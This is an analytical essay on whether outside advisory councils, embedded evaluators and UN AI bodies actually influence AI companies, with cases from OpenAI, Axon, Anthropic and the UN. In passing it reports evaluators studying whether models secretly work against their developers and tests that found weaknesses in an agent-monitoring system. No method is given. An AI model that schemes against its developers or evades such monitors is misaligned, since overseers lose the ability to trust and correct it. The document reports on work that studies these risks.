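| 25 March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shelved the feature indefinitely |

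In January OpenAI briefed the council on its progress with adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that all eight members objected. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and thought that minors would find a way to use it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reports that the company had already told them it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. OpenAI was informing the council of a decision it had announced publicly three months earlier.

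The members were right to worry about minors. At one point OpenAI's age-detection system took about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

Not all of them would have looked for erotic chats, but the system's errors would have given them access. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

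### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

Several groups had objected by the time OpenAI gave up, and technical problems had made the feature harder to build. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) draws on the Financial Times to describe them:

- Advisers warned of unhealthy attachments and harm to users' mental health.
- Some employees doubted that erotic chat had anything to do with OpenAI's mission of building AGI that benefits humanity.
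- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside".
- Engineers struggled to make models produce legal erotica reliably. When they trained on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.
- Age checks still failed too often. This account puts the error rate at about 10% of users, while the Journal's 12% refers to minors whom the system took for adults.

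If the council gave its warning only in January, after the December date had passed, it cannot have caused the first delay. When OpenAI postponed the launch again in early March, it said other products had priority and also cited internal concerns and technical challenges.

OpenAI's explanation for shelving the feature is the best evidence that the council had some influence. The company said it would do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product, which was very close to the members' first objection. However, employees had raised similar worries about compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, so OpenAI could have got the idea from them. Citing research into users' well-being also makes the company look better than admitting that investors saw little money in the feature.

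The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but its evidence is two unnamed people who said some investors had questioned the plan. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which objection mattered most. The council's warning alone did not stop the project in January. It probably contributed, though, and may have carried more weight after the Journal made it public in March.

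OpenAI seems to have found the council more useful on other subjects. In February, a month after the warning, the company was working with council members on a feature that lets adult users name a trusted person for ChatGPT to alert when the user may need support, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Advice on how to build a safety feature is easier for a company to accept than advice to drop a product its chief executive has announced.

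By June 2026 OpenAI's website listed only six council members. The company had removed Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski, along with the description of the council as an eight-person group. Neither departure has a public explanation. They may have resigned over erotic chat, become too busy, taken a conflicting job or finished an agreed term. A host can prevent such guesswork by publishing the date of each departure and a reason the member has approved.

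### The resignations from Axon's board

Axon's ethics board had a clear success before it broke up. In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on police body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell the technology on its cameras at that time. The company held off until late 2025, when it began a trial of face recognition with police in Edmonton, Canada.

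In spring 2022 the members considered Axon's proposal for a limited trial of a drone armed with a Taser, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what safeguards a trial would need, and they had started on a public report.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan also involved networks of cameras. The board had just rejected a much narrower use of Taser drones by trained police officers, and before the announcement members had begged the company to hold back.

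Axon paused the project on 5 June, three days after announcing it. The next day, nine members, including Barry Friedman and Miles Brundage, published their resignation. They wrote that they had lost faith in Axon as a partner and that the drones had no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem. Schuett counts eleven members at the time, although twelve people had voted on the trial.

Smith replied that the drone was an idea, not a product, and that he had wanted to start a public conversation. He regretted that some members had withdrawn before Axon could answer their technical questions. He gave this reply when Axon paused the project, so he evidently knew members were leaving. The resignations therefore probably helped to stop the project, but Axon had also faced three days of criticism from people who had never sat on its board.

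Axon later set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Like the old board, it gives advice but cannot veto a product. The members who had left knew what Axon had promised earlier, and new members could not easily replace that knowledge.

### Timing, publicity and pressure

| | OpenAI's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Unanimous, three months after the public announcement | 8–4, weeks before the announcement, on a narrower plan |
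| How the public heard | A newspaper report about two months later | The members' own statement within days |
| Members' means of pressure | Objections in a private meeting | A formal vote, a planned public report and a joint resignation |
| Outcome | The company shelved the feature about two months after the warning | The company paused the project three days after announcing it |

Axon consulted its board early enough, but then changed the plan from a police trial to drones in schools. Hosts should therefore have to consult again whenever they substantially change a proposal. Otherwise they can announce a more ambitious plan than the one their advisers reviewed.

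Smith's announcement also allowed the board to speak about the drone, because the confidentiality agreements, as they stood in 2019, no longer covered it once it was public. If the company had developed the drone for another year without announcing it, board members might have had to choose between staying silent and breaking their agreements.

Resigning works best when several members leave together and explain their reasons while the host can still change its mind. A company can't easily dismiss nine resignations from a board of eleven as a personal disagreement. When one member leaves without explaining why, the host can usually replace them easily.

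But members can resign only once. They then lose their access, and the host chooses their successors, who may be more agreeable. Members who stay may still do some good, as OpenAI's council apparently did on the trusted-contact feature. Members can reduce the risk of leaving too early or too late by deciding, when they join, what would make them resign. Warning the host first is often better than resigning at once, because the host can still change its plan to prevent the resignation.

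### Outside evaluators inside the company

An advisory group depends on what the company's staff choose to tell it, but it can check what managers say against the findings of embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal systems, mainly to investigate and publish.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding such evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Negotiations were difficult, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

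Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to black out narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly disagree.

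Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. To limit leaks, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluators' work. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

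Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that regulators choose the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. The company says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

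- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A longer assessment may follow in early 2027.
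- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is far more access than an advisory council normally gets. But Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was less extensive than METR had proposed.

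Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that somebody turned off a safety monitor for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report when there is no other evidence.

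OpenAI's staff also have reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, who was the main technical contact for METR, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

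OpenAI denies that it punished the employees it fired for raising safety concerns. It says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, employees who don't know which conversation got their colleagues fired may avoid talking to evaluators at all. A host can reduce this fear by writing down what staff may discuss with an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

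In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the agreements but argued they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers also consider the agreements a retreat. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so the next contracts will show whether it intends to go further.

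In October METR published the findings of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. Apollo is due to publish two reports, and an advisory group at OpenAI could ask to see the drafts, since the final versions may come out after the company has made the decisions they concern.

### A rule for notice, reply and publication

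A host can put the main duties into three sentences of the mandate:

*The company will send the group the relevant documents at least 28 days before it decides on, announces or substantially changes any project on the agreed list. A named director will answer the group's advice in writing at least seven days before the decision. Within 30 days of the decision, the company will publish the advice, any dissent and its reply, leaving out only what it has a stated reason to withhold.*

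For a model release that the directors will decide on 1 June, the dates could be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 May | The group receives the test results and the release plan |
| 18 May | The group sends its advice and any dissent to the directors |
| 25 May | The named director replies |
| 1 June | The directors decide |
| 1 July | The company publishes the advice and the reply |

The week between the reply and the decision gives members time to point out a misunderstanding, and gives the directors time to change the plan. The reply should deal with each recommendation separately and say who will do what. For the model in the hospital exercise, it might read:

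*Recommendation 1: repeat the hacking tests with a more skilled team. Accepted. The head of security will report the results by 29 May.*

*Recommendation 2: withhold the model from new customers for three months. Rejected. We will check new customers' identities instead, and the head of safety will stop new registrations if she finds more than five serious attempts at misuse in a week. Two of the eight members consider this inadequate, and we attach their reasons.*

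The mandate should list the acceptable reasons for withholding something, and embarrassment should not be one of them. As in METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the group should be free to say it disagrees with an omission without revealing what the company left out. If the director misses the deadline for replying, members should be allowed to say so.

Under this rule, OpenAI could still have launched its council on 14 October 2025, but if it had given the council its plans for erotic chat that day, it could not have announced them before 11 November. Axon would have had to consult its board again when it moved the drone from police work to schools. If it had sent the board the new plan on the day of the Uvalde shooting, it could not have announced the plan before 21 June.

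Four weeks is a long time for a company whose competitors release a new model every month or two. But much of that time can overlap with the final tests, and the host can keep the list of projects short. Emergencies need a separate provision. A company that discovers an attack in progress should be able to suspend its model at once, as long as it tells the group within 48 hours and asks for advice before switching the model back on.

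## Checking whether a group made a difference

A host can send its advisory group the documents on time, answer every recommendation in writing, and still do what it had already planned. To judge the group's influence, an outsider has to estimate what the host would have done without it.

Suppose a company's directors delay 80% of risky releases when their advisory group objects, and would have delayed 60% of them anyway. The group then accounts for a quarter of the delays:

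(80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 25%

Members who claim credit for every delay overstate their influence fourfold. In practice nobody knows the 60% figure.

Secrecy makes it harder to estimate whether a group made a difference. Outsiders learned of the unanimous warning by OpenAI's well-being council only because a newspaper reported it.

A successful warning is also hard to confirm, because the harm it prevented never happened. Suppose criminals have a 20% chance of using an AI company's model to shut down a hospital network within three years, and a new safeguard prompted by the warning cuts this to 5%. Three years without an attack are 95% likely if the safeguard works and 80% likely if it does nothing, so three quiet years raise the odds that it works by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.80).

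### Four tests for an outsider

1. Did the group produce anything, such as a report or a recorded vote? Google's 2019 council fails this test because it never met. Passing it proves little.
2. Did the group say something the host did not want to hear? Unwelcome advice would cost the host money, delay a product or contradict something its leaders have said in public. A group that always agrees may have a very careful host, or may have learned which advice is welcome.
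3. Did the host answer? A proper answer accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives a reason. Thanking the members for their valuable input doesn't count.
4. Did a decision change in a way that somebody can trace? This takes dated evidence of the host's plan before and after the advice, and some reason to think that other pressures did not cause the change. Axon's board comes close, since the company paused its drone project as members were resigning, but public criticism may have had the same effect.

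A group that fails the fourth test may still have had influence, but nobody can show it.

### The UN's advisory body

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI is a good case for these tests because much of the evidence is public. Secretary-General António Guterres convened it for 12 months from 26 October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members included technology executives, government officials and academics.

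The group easily passes the first test. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one in September 2024, after receiving more than 250 written submissions and holding 18 detailed sessions with over 500 experts.

It does less well on the second. Guterres had long pushed for global governance of AI, as The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* notes, and most of the recommendations would give the UN more to do. The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did criticise poor coordination within the UN, but it criticised governments more sharply. Seven countries had joined all of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while 118 had joined none. Members described the report as a majority consensus, so some of the 39 may not have supported every point.

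The final report made seven recommendations. By late November 2026 they stood as follows:

1. An independent scientific panel on AI: adopted. Governments created it in August 2025 through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel reports every year, as the advisory body wanted. The quarterly digests that the body proposed became briefs on subjects the panel considers necessary.
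2. A policy dialogue twice a year: adopted in weaker form. The same resolution provides for one meeting a year, lasting up to two days. The first took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). The advisory body also wanted governments to share information about serious AI incidents, which the resolution does not list among the topics.
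3. An AI standards exchange, where experts would keep a register of standards, debate their quality and look for gaps: adopted in weaker form. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists more than 870 standards and related publications. That provides a register, but a database can't hold the debate.
4. A network of centres that help countries develop AI skills: adopted. It started on 5 July 2026, according to HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute that belongs to it. By November it had 27 centres in five regions, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports.
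5. A global fund for AI: not adopted. Guterres called for $3 billion in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In November he was still describing the fund as something he had proposed.
6. A global framework for the data that developers use to train AI: undecided. Governments have asked a UN commission to run a working group on data governance, a broader subject, and to report by the General Assembly's 2026–27 session.
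7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat: adopted in weaker form. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does some of this work, and in May 2026 it opened an AI governance lab in Spain, according to UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026). But it also covers other technologies, and it shares the job of supporting the dialogue with three other UN bodies, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre*.

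Two of the seven recommendations were adopted, three were adopted in weaker form, one was not adopted and one is undecided. The network is counted as adopted, but the advisory body also wanted its centres to share computing power and training data. A stricter judge might ask for proof of that sharing and move the network into the weaker group, which would leave one adopted and four in weaker form.

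### Tracing the decisions

Five of the advisory body's seven recommendations existed in some form after two years, but the dates complicate the claim that the body caused them. It released its final report on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which already included the scientific panel and the dialogue. The final report came too late to shape that text much, but the interim report and the more than 50 consultations the group held during its work could have shaped it.

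Accounts differ on how much credit the advisory body deserves. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of a recommendation from the advisory body. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says more cautiously that the recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Compact. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) traces the panel to the Compact and doesn't mention the advisory body.

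Accounts also differ on what led to the standards exchange. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance* (2025) credits the advisory body's report, which had mentioned IEEE's own standards, while ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* credits the Compact.

The fund has the clearest paper trail. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres to propose voluntary ways of paying for AI training and skills, taking the advisory body's recommendation into account. He did so in a United Nations report in July 2025, a formal answer that passes the third test. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the request, now marks the milestone, which was the report, as "Completed". The fund still does not exist, so anyone counting completed milestones would record the one clear failure as a success.

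The advisory body partly passes the fourth test. Guterres would probably have pushed for some kind of international AI body even without the group, which may have influenced the design more than the decision to act. A researcher could check this by comparing the interim report with the drafts of the Compact that followed it, and by asking the diplomats where the wording came from.

### The scientific panel that followed

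The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Guterres had to publish selection criteria and hold an open call. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Inquirer Plus. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. These rules are stricter than those of most company councils.

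The US representative objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen its scientific panel on AI and said that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Two of the panel's members are American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The panel's task is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can set up working groups, consult outside experts and brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they can't cover military AI. The resolution gives the panel no right to see companies' internal data. For staffing, the panel must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, which donors must make public. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in its 2027–28 session, before the first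 members' terms end in February 2029.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and is due to publish its first comprehensive one in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, and that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

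Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, said it had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Requiring consensus makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it may also exclude an early warning that only a few members find convincing.

The panel can work faster when it needs to. In September it published a brief on AI agents that described July's attack on Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

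### Why adoption is not the same as effect

The UN adopted the recommendation for a network, but 27 centres can exist without training anybody, and any officials they do train may never get to use what they learned. The important effect would be an increase in the number of countries that can judge an AI model for themselves. An evaluator could count those countries now, count again in 2028, and check how many of the added countries had help from the network.

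In Fudan University's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026), Mehdi Snene, an official in the UN's digital office, warned against expecting the network to fill every gap. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress.

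Attention to AI is a poor measure of a group's effect. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But diplomats would have talked about AI much more even without a UN panel, because ChatGPT was released after the earlier debate and AI agents broke into computer systems in the summer before the later one.

The effect also depends on countries that may not want it. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international talks on AI must not become a form of world government for AI.

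In November, Guterres said that protections against AI's risks were still fragmented, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The dialogue and the network were less than five months old, so his statement is weak evidence that they have failed.

### The charge of ethics washing

Even an honest company can end up with a council that is only for show. Much of the benefit comes as soon as the company announces the council, when it gets good publicity and something to present to regulators. The costs come later, and only if the company follows advice that loses it money. The company also chooses the members, decides what they see and limits what they can repeat. Its cheapest option is to follow the easy advice and reject the rest in private.

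The members can be sincere and highly qualified, which makes the council more convincing. On this view, a council can be worse than having no council, because lawmakers may delay regulation if experts already seem to be in charge, and critics who join may stop criticising the company in public.

Research on other kinds of corporate governance gives this argument some support. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), by James Westphal and Edward Zajac, found that investors reacted well when companies announced new executive incentive plans, even if the companies never put them into practice. *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?* (2013), by Michelle Rodrigue, Michel Magnan and Charles Cho, concluded that in environmentally sensitive industries, measures such as environmental committees were mostly symbolic and did little for companies' environmental performance.

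For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring AI ethics into technology companies' products. They found a gap between the companies' stated policies and their practice. Companies often put product launches ahead of ethics work, and employees took personal risks when they raised problems.

None of these studies measured how councils of outside experts affect an AI company's behaviour. That would require comparing many similar companies with and without councils, and few AI companies are similar enough. The charge that these councils are shams is therefore plausible as a general tendency, but it isn't enough to judge any particular council.

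### Unseen advice and public dissent

Defenders of advisory groups can reply that private advice may work without leaving a trace. A manager who expects the council to object may drop a feature before anyone has written a memo about it. Confidentiality agreements like Axon's can also hide a group's successes. But a useless board would leave no trace either, so a host that relies on this defence should let somebody independent look at the records later.

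A weak group can also be useful to people other than its host. The UN panel cannot give orders, but it gives a small country's diplomats an assessment of AI that no company wrote. When nine members of Axon's advisory board resigned, the public learned what they thought of the company's drones. A company that appoints respected outsiders for show therefore risks public criticism from them if they are free to speak.

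### Evidence that would settle it

An evaluator should start by separating cheap advice from expensive advice. In this invented example, two companies each receive 20 recommendations:

| | Cheap advice accepted | Expensive advice accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Company B | 9 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Company A has the better overall rate, but its record is what ethics washing would produce, while Company B sometimes makes real sacrifices to follow advice.

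A host could also record what it intended to do. Each director would privately write down whether they favour the release and how sure they are, both before and after reading the group's advice. An outside auditor could keep the answers and publish the totals a year or two later. Directors might shade their first answers to look open-minded, but the written answers would still be much better evidence than their memories.

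For low-risk products, a company could run an experiment. If it launches 40 minor features a year, it could send 20 of them, chosen at random, to the group and compare how many it changes or later withdraws in each half. With so few launches, only a large difference would be good evidence that the group had an effect. A company should not do this with dangerous models, because the group ought to see every one.

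The host's behaviour after a clash is also evidence of the group's influence. If a group opposes a popular product and then loses its budget, its access or its most critical members, the remaining members will know not to raise similar objections. A host that instead renews the members' terms and sends them the next difficult case is much harder to accuse of ethics washing.

### Lessons from government committees

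Researchers know more about government advisory committees, partly because they leave better records. A 1972 US law requires most federal advisory committees to meet in public and make their documents available.

Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross used such records to study the committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. They looked at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted. The FDA went against the committee's advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. It was more likely to disagree when the committee was divided.

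The FDA's agreement with its advisory committees in the other 78% of cases doesn't measure the committees' influence, because the agency's staff and the committee look at much the same data and may reach the same conclusion independently. When approval follows a unanimous vote, the vote may not have persuaded the agency, since an obviously good drug would get both a unanimous vote and an easy approval.

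In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argued that scientific advice is more likely to influence action when decision-makers see it as relevant to their choices, scientifically credible and fair to the different interests involved. Improving one of these can damage another. For example, adding politicians' nominees may make a panel look fairer but its science look weaker. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an opinion piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees a similar tension in the UN's new AI panel.

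The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the UN's advisory body named as a model, lets governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. They can soften the wording, but then find it harder to disown the result. The AI panel's founding resolution gives governments no such right, so its scientists have more freedom and governments can dismiss their findings more easily.

Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulators, argues that the line between science and policy is rarely obvious. Advisers and agencies did better when they negotiated that line than when they pretended the advice was purely technical. The same applies to an AI company that asks its council whether a model is "safe enough", because that is partly a question about how much risk is acceptable.

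Relevance and credibility probably matter as much to a company's directors as to a regulator. Fairness to different interests may matter less to directors, because they answer mainly to shareholders. A regulator that ignores its advisers may also have to defend its decision in court, with their advice in the public record. A company usually doesn't have to defend such a decision in court or make the advice public, and it can close its advisory council.

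Companies can keep a similar public record voluntarily. Meta has committed to responding publicly to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, so outsiders can apply the third test to Meta without relying on a leak.
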